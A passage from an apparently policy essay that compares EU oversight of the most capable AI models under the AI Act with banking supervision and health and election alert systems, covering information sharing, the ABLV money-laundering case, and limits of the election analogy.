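| What stayed national | Daily supervision of small banks, consumer protection, deposit insurance, control of money laundering | Hospitals, vaccination, lockdowns and other emergency measures |
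| Who learns of a problem | The ECB and national supervisors, in joint teams | All member states and the Commission, within 24 hours of a national authority learning of the threat |

In banking, the powers that stayed national soon caused problems. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused the Latvian bank ABLV of money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB had supervised the bank's finances, but Latvia was responsible for controlling money laundering. States shared more power in 2024, again after a failure, when the EU created an anti-money-laundering authority that will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms from 2028.

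For the most capable AI models, the AI Act resembles the banking system in that the largest companies answer to Brussels, but it lacks the joint teams that keep national supervisors informed. The AI Office may bring in national experts when it monitors AI systems, but does not have to. Its incident reports are also shared less widely than health alerts, which every government sees within a day. Lawmakers could add the health rule to the AI Act without taking power from anyone. A similar alert among election authorities would help when the same fake network moves from one campaign to the next.

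A larger transfer of power is less likely. Governments gave up banking supervision partly because they wanted access to shared funds, and an existing treaty article allowed it. Neither condition holds for AI. Romania's annulled election led to a Commission case and revised guidelines, but no state gave up a power because of it.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

Unlike harms to an election, most harms from AI have no fixed date and can recur, so a slow but competent regulator is more useful against them than during a campaign. This weakens the case for using election-style emergency measures in every area of AI policy.

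Elections also involve political speech, which constitutions protect with special care. If the Commission wrongly restricts an AI model, the economic damage may be large, since hospitals and businesses may depend on that model. But the restriction does not silence a candidate, and lifting it a month later still helps. Officials can therefore accept a higher risk of error with an AI model than with a campaign video, provided they correct mistakes quickly.

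Governments' motives differ too. A governing party may gain from silencing its opponents online, but it has no comparable interest in letting criminals attack hospitals, so it is safer to trust it with the power to restrict a dangerous system. Governments should be trusted less when the state itself uses the system, since a police force that buys facial recognition software, for example, has an interest in a lenient supervisor. The AI Act partly addresses this, because its rule on independent supervisors for election systems also covers AI in policing, migration and justice. But police and migration authorities that develop such systems themselves may keep the technical files on their own premises, where only supervisors with security clearance can read them.

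Elections also give regulators regular practice. The EU has several national votes in most years, each with a known date and many outside observers, and authorities have used those dates to schedule round tables and stress tests. Cyberattacks on hospitals don't come on known dates, so the AI Office and national cybersecurity authorities would have to choose when to hold a joint exercise. A company that joins an exercise before a German election because voters are watching may have less reason to join one on hospital cyberattacks.
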